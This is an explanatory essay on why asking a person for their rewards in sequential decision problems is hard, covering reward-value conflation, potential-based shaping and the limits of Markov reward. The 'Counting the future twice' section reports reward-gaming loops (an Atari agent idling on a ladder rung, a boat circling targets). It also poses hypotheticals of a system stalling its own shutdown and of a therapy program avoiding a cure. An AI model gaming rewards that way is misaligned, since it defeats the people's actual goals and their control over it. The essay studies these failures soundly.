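# Why it is hard to ask an agent for its reward in sequential decision problems

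## Linked decisions and the idea of asking for rewards

In a sequential decision problem, someone makes a series of choices, and each choice affects the situation in which they make the next one. For example, a student decides every evening whether to study, and a child walking home from school decides at each corner which way to go. Researchers commonly model such a person as acting on a *reward*, a number that expresses how good or bad each situation is in itself. Reward elicitation means finding out those numbers for a particular person.

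In this section, the respondent is the person who has the rewards, and the learner is the party who wants to know them. The learner may be a teacher, a firm or a computer program, and may want to predict the respondent's behaviour, make decisions on the respondent's behalf, or influence what the respondent does. A record of past behaviour is not enough for any of these purposes once circumstances change. A child who goes to the park every afternoon may love the park or may just dislike the road home, and the two explanations lead to different forecasts of what he will do once the town builds a quieter road. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called the reward function, rather than any rule of behaviour, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). A learner who wants to influence the respondent also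 needs to know how large the rewards are. *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) gives the example of a seller who misjudges the scale of a car buyer's rewards and so may offer five dollars off and achieve nothing.

Several researchers have argued that asking someone for their rewards, though the obvious way to learn them, will work poorly when decisions are linked. Their reasons depend on a distinction between reward and value that the standard model makes precise.

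### The model

That model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts:

- a set of states, S, which are the situations the respondent can be in;
- a set of actions, A;
- transition probabilities, where P(s,a,s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function, where R(s) is the reward for being in state s;
- a discount factor γ, strictly between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that come later.

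"Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the respondent got there. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 per cent as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps away for 81 per cent. Zhang and Parkes attach rewards to states alone. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012; first presented in 2009) lets the reward depend on the action too, using the notation r(s,a).

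A policy, π, is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that the respondent can expect from that state onward, counting the state itself. Value obeys the Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s,a,s′) V(s′)

Here a is the action that the policy picks in s, and the sum runs over every possible next state s′. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted average value of the respondent's next state. Each V on the right has its own Bellman equation, so a problem with n states gives n equations in n unknowns, which have exactly one solution because γ is below 1. Although the rewards enter these equations as separate numbers, each state's value can depend on the reward of every state that the policy may reach from it.

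The action value Q(s,a) is what the respondent can expect from taking action a once, now, and following the policy afterwards:

Q(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s,a,s′) V(s′)

The right-hand side looks the same as before, but a can now be any action, including one the policy would never pick. In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q. When V and Q refer to an optimal policy, the advantage of an action, Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how far the action falls short of the best one available, counting later rewards as well. It is zero for a best action and negative for the rest.

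Ordinary speech has no separate words for these quantities, so a question such as "how good is it to be there?" could be about R or V, and "how good would it be to do that?" could be about Q or the advantage.

### A child walking home

Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, tested their methods on a simulated child walking home from school. The map is a grid of sixteen squares, with the school in one corner, home in the opposite corner, a park on the top edge and road everywhere else. At each step the child moves one square in a compass direction or stays put. He enjoys the park and dislikes the road, and the walk ends when he gets home. In their drawing, the child goes to the park and stays there, but his parents want him to come home, preferably without stopping at the park.

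A smaller version can be worked out by hand. Each step on the road has a reward of −1, and each step in the park has a reward of +1. Reaching home gives a reward of 2, once, and ends the walk. The discount factor is 0.9. In two of the three kinds of test case that Zhang and Parkes generated, they drew the child's reward at random from between 0.5 and 1.5 for the park and between 1 and 2 for home. The park and home rewards here are within those ranges. Their discount factor was 0.7, so the child here is more patient than theirs.

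In the basic version the park is closed, and a child on the road can only stay where he is or go home. Each action has a certain outcome, so the sum in the Bellman equation has a single term. Nothing follows home, which makes its value the same as its reward, 2. For a child who goes straight home,

V(road) = −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8

A child who never leaves the road collects −1, then −0.9, then −0.81 and so on, which adds up to −10. Going home is worth 0.8, so it is the optimal policy. Staying for one step and then going home is worth Q(road, stay) = −1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.28. The advantage of staying is therefore −0.28 − 0.8 = −1.08, and the advantage of going home is 0.

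So the road has a reward of −1 and a value of 0.8. The child dislikes being on it, but it is a good place to be when he is on his way home. Opening the park would give him somewhere else to go without changing any of the rewards.

### Asking and watching

Direct elicitation means asking the respondent about their preferences. In the methods that Zhang and Parkes have in mind, the learner uses each answer to narrow the bounds on the respondent's utility function, a numerical measure of preference. They grant that this has worked in designing user interfaces and in combinatorial auctions, where people bid on bundles of goods. Regan and Boutilier count auctions among the non-sequential problems. In such problems, a respondent can judge an outcome without considering which further decisions it makes possible or rules out.

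Indirect elicitation means inferring preferences from what the respondent does. Economists have long called this revealed preference. For MDPs it is usually called inverse reinforcement learning, because it looks for a reward that would explain given behaviour, the reverse of finding behaviour to suit a given reward. Most of these methods use only observation. In policy teaching, the learner also offers incentives and watches how the behaviour changes. Policy teaching was the subject of Zhang's 2007 undergraduate thesis at Harvard, both 2008 papers, and *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009).

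An agent can reveal its reward through behaviour just by acting in accordance with it, but to answer a question about the reward, it has to know the reward and be able to express it. Zhang and Parkes explicitly assume that their respondent plans well in the long run, but they also state that this need not mean it "knows, or understands, its underlying preferences". A child may choose the park every day without knowing what a minute there is worth to him. Good planning is still a strong assumption, though, and a learner who only watches has to make it or a similar one.

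Regan and Boutilier explain why rewards in particular need eliciting. A learner can estimate transition probabilities from data, and in many applications these stay fairly stable, but rewards differ from one user to the next and do not appear directly in the data. Much of the literature on reinforcement learning nonetheless assumes that the learner observes the reward as it goes along. Regan and Boutilier call this assumption a "convenient fiction", true only in special settings with simple and objective measures of performance.

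These papers use the word "agent" for different parties. In policy teaching, the agent is the respondent, for instance the child, and the learner is called the "interested party". In most work on reinforcement learning, the agent is the learner. The meaning can also change within one paper. Zhang and Parkes use "agent" for the person with the unknown rewards, but when they describe earlier work by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, in which a program takes over a human expert's reward and acts on it, they call the program a "machine agent". A sentence such as "the agent does not know the reward" can therefore describe either a computer that lacks information or a person who lacks insight into themselves.

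### The first objections to asking

In their introduction, Zhang and Parkes briefly raise doubts about asking an agent for its rewards. When states are interdependent, they write, it is hard for the agent to report the rewards of single states accurately. Asking about whole policies does not help much, because there are many policies and the agent will have explicitly considered only a few. Their most important objection is that asking is intrusive.

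A policy assigns an action to every state, so with k actions and n states there are kⁿ policies. The largest maps that Zhang and Parkes report on had 20 states and 5 actions, which gives 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, policies. That is too many to ask anyone to rank completely. The number matters less if the learner only asks the respondent to compare two or three policies, but the respondent still has to work out what each would lead to.

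The remark about interdependent states needs more interpretation, because in an MDP the values of states depend on one another but the rewards do not. The road has a reward of −1 whatever the park or home may be worth. The claim makes most sense as one about people, who tend to think about where a state leads and find it hard to set that aside when asked only about the state itself.

Zhang and Parkes explain the objection about intrusiveness in their other paper. They share the practical worry, raised by earlier critics they cite, that some questions are too hard to answer and that the process is prone to error. Their own objection is that an interested party who cannot make the respondent act in a certain way has little reason to think it can make the respondent sit through a long and demanding interview. This is convincing for a website and its visitors, but much weaker when the respondent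 wants the learner's help, as when a person sets up a program to make decisions for them. The other difficulties are unchanged in that case.

Regan and Boutilier consider this willing kind of respondent and name three difficulties. The first is that the respondent has to turn a sense of which states and actions are good or bad into exact numbers, which people find extremely hard. The second is that the model needs a reward for every combination of state and action. One of their test problems, sharing three units of computing resource between two servers, has 90 states and 10 actions, so it needs 900 rewards. They note that some structure can reduce this number, for instance when a state's reward is built up from the rewards of its separate attributes.

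Their third difficulty is that respondents may conflate immediate reward with long-term value, because a state can seem good or bad according to which other states it makes reachable. The remark about interdependent states did not explain this mechanism. A child on the road who answers "0.8" when asked for his reward has correctly reported the state's long-term value instead. A learner who records that answer as R(road) will wrongly conclude that the child enjoys standing in the road. More careful arithmetic by the child would not fix this. Regan and Boutilier say that their own method, which asks yes-or-no questions about single rewards, addresses precision but not the conflation.

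The papers state these claims briefly and don't test them. Zhang and Parkes give no source for the sentence about interdependent states. Regan and Boutilier cite a decision theory textbook for the difficulty with precise numbers, but nothing for the conflation of reward with value. Their experiments could not have revealed the problem either. The child in Zhang and Parkes is a simulation that always plans perfectly and is never asked anything. In Regan and Boutilier's tests, a computer answers the questions by looking up the true reward, so the tests involve neither confusion between value and reward nor difficulty in giving a number. The results show how quickly the methods work when the answers are correct, but the objections question whether the answers would be correct.

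Many of the things people care about have no price, a further difficulty that neither list includes. Zhang and Parkes were clearly not thinking only of money, since the parents in their examples can offer television time and the teachers gold stars. But they do not give the lack of a price as a reason why a child or a student would struggle to state a reward. *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, by Zhang, Chen and Parkes, comes closest when it considers changes to a person's surroundings that are "not limited to monetary incentives". The phrase is about what an interested party may offer or alter, and does not address how well the person receiving it could put a number on it.

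## How the worth of one state depends on the others

Regan and Boutilier listed reward-value conflation as the last of three difficulties. It occurs when someone answers a question about reward with a judgment of value. With the park closed, the child who answers 0.8 for a road whose reward is −1 gets even the sign wrong.

### One reward and many values

The answer 0.8 combines the reward for the road with the discounted reward for home, and it assumes that the child leaves the road at once. If he plans to dawdle there for one step first, the value drops to −0.28. If he dislikes what is for dinner, so that home has a reward of 1 instead of 2, the value is −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1. Opening the park next to the road has the largest effect. Staying in the park forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, which raises the value of the road to −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.

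| What the child expects to do | Reward of the road | Value of the road |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight home | −1 | 0.8 |
| Dawdle one step, then go home | −1 | −0.28 |
| Go straight home to a bad dinner | −1 | −0.1 |
| Go to the park and stay there | −1 | 8 |

The child dislikes the road as much after the park opens as he did before, but he can now go from it to somewhere better. A learner who treated these values as rewards would wrongly conclude that he came to love the road on the day the park opened. The values also depend on what the child expects, even when he is mistaken, so a child who has not heard that the park is closed will still answer 8.

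### Counting the future twice

Suppose a program plans the child's walk and has recorded 0.8 as the reward of the road. The park is closed. The program has the right figure for home, where value and reward are both 2. It computes the value of staying on the road forever as 0.8 + 0.72 + 0.648 + … = 8, and the value of going home as 0.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.6. It therefore keeps the child on the road, which has a true value of −10, although going home has a true value of 0.8.

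The recorded 0.8 is the sum of −1 for the road and 1.8 for getting home one step later. A planning program already adds up future rewards, so when it evaluates going home it counts the 1.8 twice and gets −1 + 1.8 + 1.8 = 2.6. The error is much larger for staying on the road, because each step there adds another 1.8 for an arrival that never happens. With discounting, these additions total 18, which turns the true value of −10 into 8.

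Confusing values with rewards does not always change the plan. With the park open, a child who reports values gives 8 for the road, 10 for the park and 2 for home. The program then computes 80 for staying on the road and 8 + 0.9 × 100 = 98 for moving to the park and staying there. It sends him to the park, which is what he wants.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that conflating means with ends is dangerous when the program cannot often visit a state with a high reward but can visit, without limit, another state with a high value and a low reward. Home and the road fit this description, but the park does not, because the child can enjoy it for as long as he stays.

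Their own example has three states and shows how little conflation it can take. A program starts in a common state with a reward of 0, which it manages to leave only with a small probability ε at each step. It then reaches a state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on. Moving on takes it to a goal with a large reward M, and from there it returns to the common state. Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its average reward per step, without discounting. The value of a state is then the extra reward, over and above that average, that the program can expect from starting there. They define the degree of conflation, β, by the mixture

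recorded reward = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

where β = 0 means no conflation and β = 1 means that value has replaced reward altogether. (They also allow a change of scale and an added constant, neither of which affects the best policy in a task that never ends.)

Suppose M = 20 and ε = 1/100. The intended route, which loops through the costly state to the goal, earns about 0.19 per step. The costly state is very hard to reach and leads straight to the goal, so its value is about 18.6 higher than the common state's, while the goal's is 19.8 higher. At β = 0.07, with the common state set to 0, the recorded reward of the costly state is about 0.37 instead of −1. The loop then appears to earn 0.20 per step, and staying in the costly state appears to earn 0.37. The program therefore stays there, and its true average is −1, the worst any policy can achieve. Marklund and colleagues prove that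 for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, this happens once M is large enough and ε small enough.

The child's walk tolerates much more confusion between reward and value. Mixing the two in the same way gives the road a recorded reward of −1 + 1.8β, and staying there is better than going home only if this exceeds 0.2, which requires β to be above two thirds. A child whose answer lay halfway between his reward and his value would still get home. The harm from a given confusion therefore depends heavily on the environment, and a learner cannot determine it from the answers alone.

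The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues concede that rewards learned in practice are unlikely to be an exact mixture of this kind. But they point to a similar problem in a system that Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained to play Atari games using rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. Completing the level ends the game, so the program can reach the goal only once, but it can stand on the top rung indefinitely. The program received learned reward for being on the top rung, and it stayed there.

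Programmers who write rewards by hand have produced similar results. In a boat-racing game with rewards for hitting targets along the course, a program drove in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the lap. Another program, rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to its destination, circled the destination without arriving. Even designers who know exactly what they want often deliberately reward steps towards it, because a program learns faster when it gets some sign of success before the end.

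Marklund and colleagues also offer two hypothetical cases with more at stake. Therapists treat obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking patients to resist a compulsion, at first for perhaps a minute and later for longer. A program rewarded for every short abstention could keep producing them and never cure the patient, since a cure would end the sessions. Similarly, if a person wants a system to shut itself down, a reward for each step towards shutdown gives the system a reason to keep taking steps and never finish.

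### Means and ends

Being on the road is worth 0.8, which is the sum of −1 for its own sake and 1.8 as a means of getting home. This split puts numbers on an old distinction between what Marklund and colleagues call terminal goals, which a person wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which a person wants because of what they lead to.

One example is Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. She may enjoy vegetables more, in which case the assistant should cook them more often. Or she may dislike them but eat them for her health, in which case, if she would love ice cream, the assistant should look for a healthier one. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) make the same point about chess in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. A player who cares only about winning will usually prefer a line of play that captures the opponent's queen, but the capture itself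 has no reward. A program that rewarded the capture might pursue queens when it could have won.

People have good reason to confuse immediate reward with the total, Q. To choose a car, a buyer has to consider how well it will age, and to choose from a menu, a diner may consider the effect on their health. They need the total to choose, but they never have to work out how much of it is immediate reward. "That's a good car" is a useful judgment that already includes years of expected repairs. People get plenty of practice at judging totals like this and find out when they are badly wrong, but in ordinary life they rarely need to judge the reward on its own.

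One could word the question more carefully and ask how good it would be to spend one step on the road if nothing came afterwards. In the model, the answer is −1. The child can perhaps answer this, but it is much harder to say how good it is to hold a job offer, or to be halfway through a degree, if nothing will come of it.

Something valued as a means can also become an end. Marklund and colleagues mention a common evolutionary explanation of why the desires for food and play seem to be built in. On this account, eating and playing serve reproduction only indirectly, yet animals want them for their own sake. Something similar may happen within one life, when a person takes up running for their health and after a year values it for its own sake. The model must include a definite number for the reward of running, but the runner may have no idea how much of their enthusiasm belongs in it.

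### Why the learner wants the reward anyway

Although people rarely have to think about rewards, there is reason to ask for them because a reward, unlike a value, can stay the same when the environment changes. If the learner knows that the rewards are −1 for the road, 1 for the park and 2 for home, it can work out that the value of the road rises from 0.8 to 8 when the park opens and falls back when the park closes. A learner that has only the 0.8 knows the road's value for just one map and one plan. If it recorded 8 as the road's reward while the park was open, then after the park closes it will compute 80 for staying on the road and 9.8 for going home.

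Incentives change the environment too. Zhang and Parkes assume that someone who receives an incentive adds it to their own reward when planning. Suppose the child's parents want to offer a treat at home that will make him choose home over the park. Staying in the park is worth 10 to him and home is worth 2, so a treat worth slightly more than 8 will do. If his parents have recorded the park's value as its reward, their numbers correctly predicted his walk to the park, but they will now think that he gets 10 there at every step, or 100 in all, and that the treat must be worth more than 98. They will offer about twelve times too much or decide that they can't offer enough.

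### Reporting values or actions instead

The learner could instead ask for what people are used to judging and treat the answers as what they are. Values do no harm if the learner knows that they are values. From the road, it only has to look one step ahead and see that home, at 2, beats the road, at 0.8. It can even recover the reward by rearranging the Bellman equation:

R(s) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s,a,s′) V(s′)

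For the road this gives 0.8 − 0.9 × 2 = −1. So the learner can recover the reward from a value report, provided that it also knows the values of the neighbouring states, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the policy the respondent had in mind. It is easy to get the policy wrong. If the child intends to dawdle and says −0.28, but the learner assumes that he will go straight home, it will compute −0.28 − 1.8 = −2.08 and conclude that he dislikes the road about twice as much as he does. If his answer mixes reward and value, the learner cannot separate them without knowing the proportions.

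Asking for the best action in each state requires no numbers and only sixteen answers for the child's map, far fewer than ranking all the policies would. But each answer reveals little about the rewards. With the park closed, going home is better than staying on the road forever whenever home's reward is above −10, so if the child answers "go home", the parents learn almost nothing about how much the child wants to be there.

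Advantages are more informative because they also show how much worse the other actions are. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that a program with the exact advantages needs no reward function or planning, because it can take the action with the highest advantage in each state. On the road with the park closed, that action is going home, which has an advantage of 0, compared with −1.08 for staying.

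The program still behaves correctly if it treats exact advantages as rewards. Along any route, the discounted advantages add up to the true total minus the value of the starting state. Staying on the road for ever therefore comes to −10 − 0.8 = −10.8, and going home comes to 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. Every route from the road loses the same 0.8, so their order stays the same and no reward is counted twice.

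But human answers will not be exact. Suppose the child likes to sound encouraging and adds 1.5 to every score, giving 1.5 for going home and 0.42 for staying. A program that picks the higher score still goes home. One that treats the scores as rewards computes a total of 4.2 for staying forever, so it stays. Knox and colleagues studied this kind of loop with simulated answers on 90 small grid maps. In 75 of 1,080 runs, using the learned advantages as rewards led to a different result from picking the highest advantage. In 73 of those 75, they could predict which method would do better from whether the total reward of the most rewarding loop was positive or negative and whether the task ever ended under the best policy.

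Even when the program uses the scores properly, the respondent has to be a good planner, because an action's advantage depends on the best course of action afterward. This is a lot to ask of someone who wants help with planning. Marklund and Van Roy observe that people build AI systems partly to make decisions that people cannot make well, and a program that only copies the respondent's judgment of the best action repeats the respondent's mistakes.

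The respondent's beliefs about the environment must be right as well. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, a person's reward is large for reaching a treasure, with a small penalty for each step. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, close to the treasure, and so recommends moving left. A robot that follows this advice runs into a dead end. If the robot knows the true layout and assumes that the person does too, it will wrongly infer that there is a large reward on the left.

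The environment also has to stay as it was when the respondent answered. Opening the park lowers the advantage of going home from 0 to 0.8 − 8 = −7.2, although the child feels the same about the road, the park and home as before. Knox and colleagues otherwise favour using advantages directly, but one reason they give for wanting a reward function is that it performs better when the transitions change.

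In many situations, all three conditions hold well enough. Parents who know the neighbourhood and want a program to guide their child home along the usual streets can tell it which way to turn at each corner without mentioning a reward. But they would need to know the rewards to predict where he will go after the park opens, or to choose a treat that will bring him home.

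## Why there is no single right answer to report

Even a child who never confuses reward with value and answers honestly has no single correct reward to report for the road, because many different sets of rewards describe the same preferences.

With the park closed, the child in the example has a reward of −1 on the road and 2 at home. A second child might have a reward of +1 on the road and 22 at home. The first dislikes the road and the second enjoys it, yet both go straight home. Spending n steps on the road and then going home is worth −10 + 12 × 0.9ⁿ to the first child and 10 + 12 × 0.9ⁿ to the second. The second child's total is always higher by 20, so the two rank all routes, and all gambles between routes, in the same order.

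### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a general recipe for changing rewards without changing the best policy. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, which they call its potential, and replace the reward by

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The reward may now depend on the next state, s′, as well as on the state and action. The potential is 0 once the task has ended.

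Each step's reward changes by the discounted potential of the state the respondent enters minus the potential of the state they leave. The first step of a route adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the total, and the second step, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, as do all the later ones, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every route from the same starting state. The second child's rewards come from changing the first child's in this way, with a potential of −20 for both road and home.

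The program that circled its destination on a bicycle was rewarded for getting closer and not penalized for moving away. If the reward had come from a potential that rises near the destination, the program would have lost as much by moving away as it gained by getting closer. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of this kind to extra rewards that do not come from a potential. They also prove that only extra rewards that come from a potential are safe in general, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

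The optimal value of each state can itself serve as the potential. In the basic example, this means 0.8 for the road and 2 for home:

- Going home: −1 + 0.9 × 2 − 0.8 = 0
- Staying on the road: −1 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −1.08
- Being at home: 2 + 0 − 2 = 0

A child who scores staying on the road at −1.08 and everything else at 0 is reporting the advantages. That answer is just as correct as scores of −1 and 2, although the numbers look very different. This is why a program can treat exact advantages as rewards and still plan correctly.

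However, the numbers are correct only as a set. Suppose the learner asks about one state at a time, and the child answers +1 for the road, as the second child would, but 2 for home, as the first would. The program then computes 10 for staying on the road and 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 for going home, so it wrongly keeps him on the road, even though each number comes from a correct set. To avoid this, the child has to use the same potentials for every answer without knowing that he is using any.

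### The unit and the zero point

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also doesn't change the best policy. The child could say −10 and 20 instead of −1 and 2. But the scale matters when someone wants to add a reward of their own. With the park open, the parents needed a treat worth slightly more than 8 to bring the child home. If he had doubled all his numbers, they would compute 16, so they have to know what a treat is worth on his scale. Shaping doesn't change the treat they need. With the second child's rewards, the park has a reward of 3, so staying there is worth 30 and home is worth 22, and the gap is still 8.

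Adding the same number to every reward is also harmless in tasks that never end or always last equally long, but the length of the child's walk depends on what he does. If he adds 3 to both rewards, the road has 2 and home has 5. Staying on the road is now worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20, and going home is worth only 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5. He collects the extra 3 at every step if he stays, but only twice if he goes home. The second child avoids this problem because his home reward is higher by 20, which is exactly what an extra 2 per step is worth to someone who stays on the road forever.

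*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes the same reversal in a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 until the program reaches a goal. If the reward per step changes to +1, the best policy is to avoid the goal. Knox and colleagues report running into this problem in their own experiments.

A child who rates places from 1 to 5 could easily give 2 for the road and 5 for home. But no pair of ratings on that scale, used as rewards, would make going home the better choice. Even with the lowest rating for the road and the highest for home, staying on the road is worth 10 and going home is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The model assigns 0 to everything after the walk ends, so to use the ratings, the learner has to know which one means "no better or worse than the walk being over". The ratings themselves do not contain this information.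 If that rating is 3, subtracting 3 from the child's ratings gives back the rewards, −1 for the road and 2 for home.

### What unlimited data can settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much a learner could find out from unlimited data of various kinds, assuming that the respondent produces the data exactly as the learner believes. For each kind, it identifies all the rewards that would lead to the same data, which the learner therefore cannot tell apart. The table gives the main results, leaving out rewards for moves that the respondent could never make. In the table, a segment is a stretch of a route.

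| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| The best actions in every state | Shaping, the unit, how much worse the other actions are, and how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Actions of someone who makes costly mistakes less often | Shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Exact total rewards of complete routes | Shaping with a potential of 0 at the start |
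| Choices between gambles over complete routes | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and the unit |
| Comparisons of segments, with mistakes that depend on the difference in total reward | Nothing |
| Comparisons of segments, without mistakes | The unit, and in some environments more |

An agent's best actions alone show very little about its reward. If going home and being home both score 0, going home is best whether staying on the road scores −0.001, −1,000 or any other negative number.

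The frequency of a respondent's mistakes can show how much better one action is than another. In the model that Skalse and colleagues use, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × advantage), where β measures how consistently the respondent chooses well. With β = 1, a child for whom staying has an advantage of −1.08 goes home about 75 per cent of the time. If the advantage were −5, he would go home more than 99 per cent of the time. A respondent who never makes mistakes reveals only how the actions rank, not how far apart they are. But mistakes give this extra information only if they follow the formula, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people are rarely either perfect planners or noisy in just this way.

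Comparisons of segments can rule out shaping because some of them compare a single step with no step at all. The first child would rather have nothing than a step on the road, while the second would rather have the step. Ruling out shaping therefore depends on the awkward question of how good a state would be if nothing came afterwards.

The remaining ambiguity about the reward may not matter if the learner only wants the best policy for the same environment, because most of these kinds of data are enough to find it. Error-free comparisons are an exception when actions have uncertain outcomes, because a ranking of outcomes does not show which risks are worth taking.

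A change in the environment can make the ambiguity much worse. Suppose the child can take a bus that takes him home half the time and to the park the other half, and his reward for the ride depends on where he ends up. Data based on action values determine only the average of the two rewards. An average of 1 could come from 1 and 1, or from 101 and −99. If the bus starts going home every time, the learner cannot tell what the ride is worth to the child. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen for every action whose outcomes change. Their proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state, so it does not apply to a model with rewards on states alone. They suggest gathering data in several environments to reduce the ambiguity.

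### Preferences that no reward can express

For some preferences, no set of rewards is correct. Suppose the child passes two corners on his way home, and at each he can take the sunny or the shady side of the street. He wants to take each side once, in either order. Let a and b be his rewards for sun and shade at the first corner, and c and d his discounted rewards for sun and shade at the second. The two walks that use both sides are worth a + d and b + c, and the two that use only one side are worth a + c and b + d. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so no choice of rewards can make both of the walks he wants better than both of the others.

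Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that a Markov reward, which depends only on the present step, cannot express a wish of this form. Another of their examples is always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no such reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies became more varied. The experiment shows that the failures go beyond a few contrived cases, but not how often people want something that rewards cannot express, because people's preferences are not random sets of policies.

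Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This weakens one of the main reasons for wanting a reward, which is that it can stay the same when the environment changes.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify exactly which preferences rewards can express. They start from a respondent who compares histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and gambles over histories. A Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

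- *Completeness.* The respondent can compare any two gambles, even if only to call them equally good.
- *Transitivity.* Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence.* Someone who prefers A to B also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, if everything else in the gamble is the same.
- *Continuity.* If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
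- *Temporal γ-indifference.* Putting the same step in front of both A and B multiplies the difference between them by that step's discount factor.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced the first four axioms in their theory of utility. They already guarantee a kind of reward, which is the amount each new step adds to the utility of the whole history. That reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, but with the fifth axiom it depends only on the latest step. The child who likes variety violates the fifth axiom because he prefers shade after sun and sun after shade, and discounting can shrink a preference but cannot reverse it.

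Given the discount factors, these axioms determine the reward up to its unit, because this respondent also compares histories with an empty one, in which nothing happens. This seems to rule out shaping.

A person's attitude to risk can also violate the fifth axiom. Suppose someone first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, which averages 1.5. Choosing the opposite of what they received always gives a total of 1. Someone who dislikes variation enough will choose the opposite, but then their best choice depends on what they received before. Weng (2017), in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, points out that an expected total ignores concern about variation, which matters most to someone who will face the decision only a few times.

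Fairness can conflict with the independence axiom. A parent with one treat and two children may be equally happy for either child to have it, yet prefer tossing a coin to handing it to one of them. The axiom implies that the coin toss is no better than giving the treat to either child outright.

Completeness excludes people who cannot compare two things at all, which is different from finding them equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) emphasises that writing down a reward means assuming that all the goods involved are comparable. One alternative is to give each step several numbers, one for each kind of good. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that such rewards can pick out any set of acceptable policies, provided the policies involve no randomness. But the respondent then has to report several numbers for each step.

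Psychologists have found that people's choices violate the first four axioms in many ways. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals can be rational even if their behaviour is not. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it does not help a learner, because the learner has only the person's answers and behaviour to work from.

### Enlarging the state

The usual remedy is to include more of the past in the state. If the model splits the second corner into "second corner after sun" and "second corner after shade", the child can report a reward of 1 for switching sides and 0 for repeating. The person who dislikes variation needs a state that records the outcome they got by chance, and the parent needs one that records whether there was a coin toss. Bowling and colleagues recommend this remedy for the risk example, but Abel and colleagues warn that the number of possible histories grows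 very quickly with their length.

The enlarged model also requires more answers. On the child's map, sixteen squares and five actions require 80 rewards. If he cares about walking in a straight line, each state must also record his previous move, which brings the number to about 400. If each state recorded all his previous moves, there would be almost ten million histories for the first ten steps alone, ignoring the edges of the map.

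Someone also has to know in advance which parts of the past matter. If the learner leaves out the first corner, the child may honestly give different answers about the second on different days, and the learner may mistake this for carelessness.

If a state's reward is the sum of separate rewards for ten yes-or-no features, ten numbers and a baseline are enough to specify the rewards of all 1,024 possible states. Such a sum requires *preferential independence*, a condition associated with *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975). A group of features is preferentially independent of the rest if the respondent ranks its combinations in the same order whatever values the other features take. Carrying an umbrella fails this test because whether a person wants one depends on whether it is raining. With three or more features,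 and under some technical conditions, the reward can be written as a sum if every group of features is preferentially independent of the rest.

The same condition applies across time, because a route's total is a sum over its steps. The child who likes variety doesn't meet it, because what he prefers at the second corner depends on what happened at the first.

Zhang and Parkes's largest maps have 20 states and 5 actions, so they need 100 rewards if each state-action pair has its own. Those 100 numbers are enough to rank all 95 trillion policies, but only because the model excludes most of the ways a person might rank them. The respondent's preferences also don't determine all 100 numbers. Shaping leaves one number per state free, so in a task that never ends, the respondent could score staying put at 0 in all 20 states without misrepresenting any preference between policies. The choice of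 unit fixes one more number, so those preferences determine at most 79.

Finding a suitable reward is much easier if the respondent can name one best policy. Abel and colleagues' method then only has to compare that policy with those that differ from it in a single state. With 20 states and four other actions in each, there are 80 such policies.

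## What people do when they assign rewards

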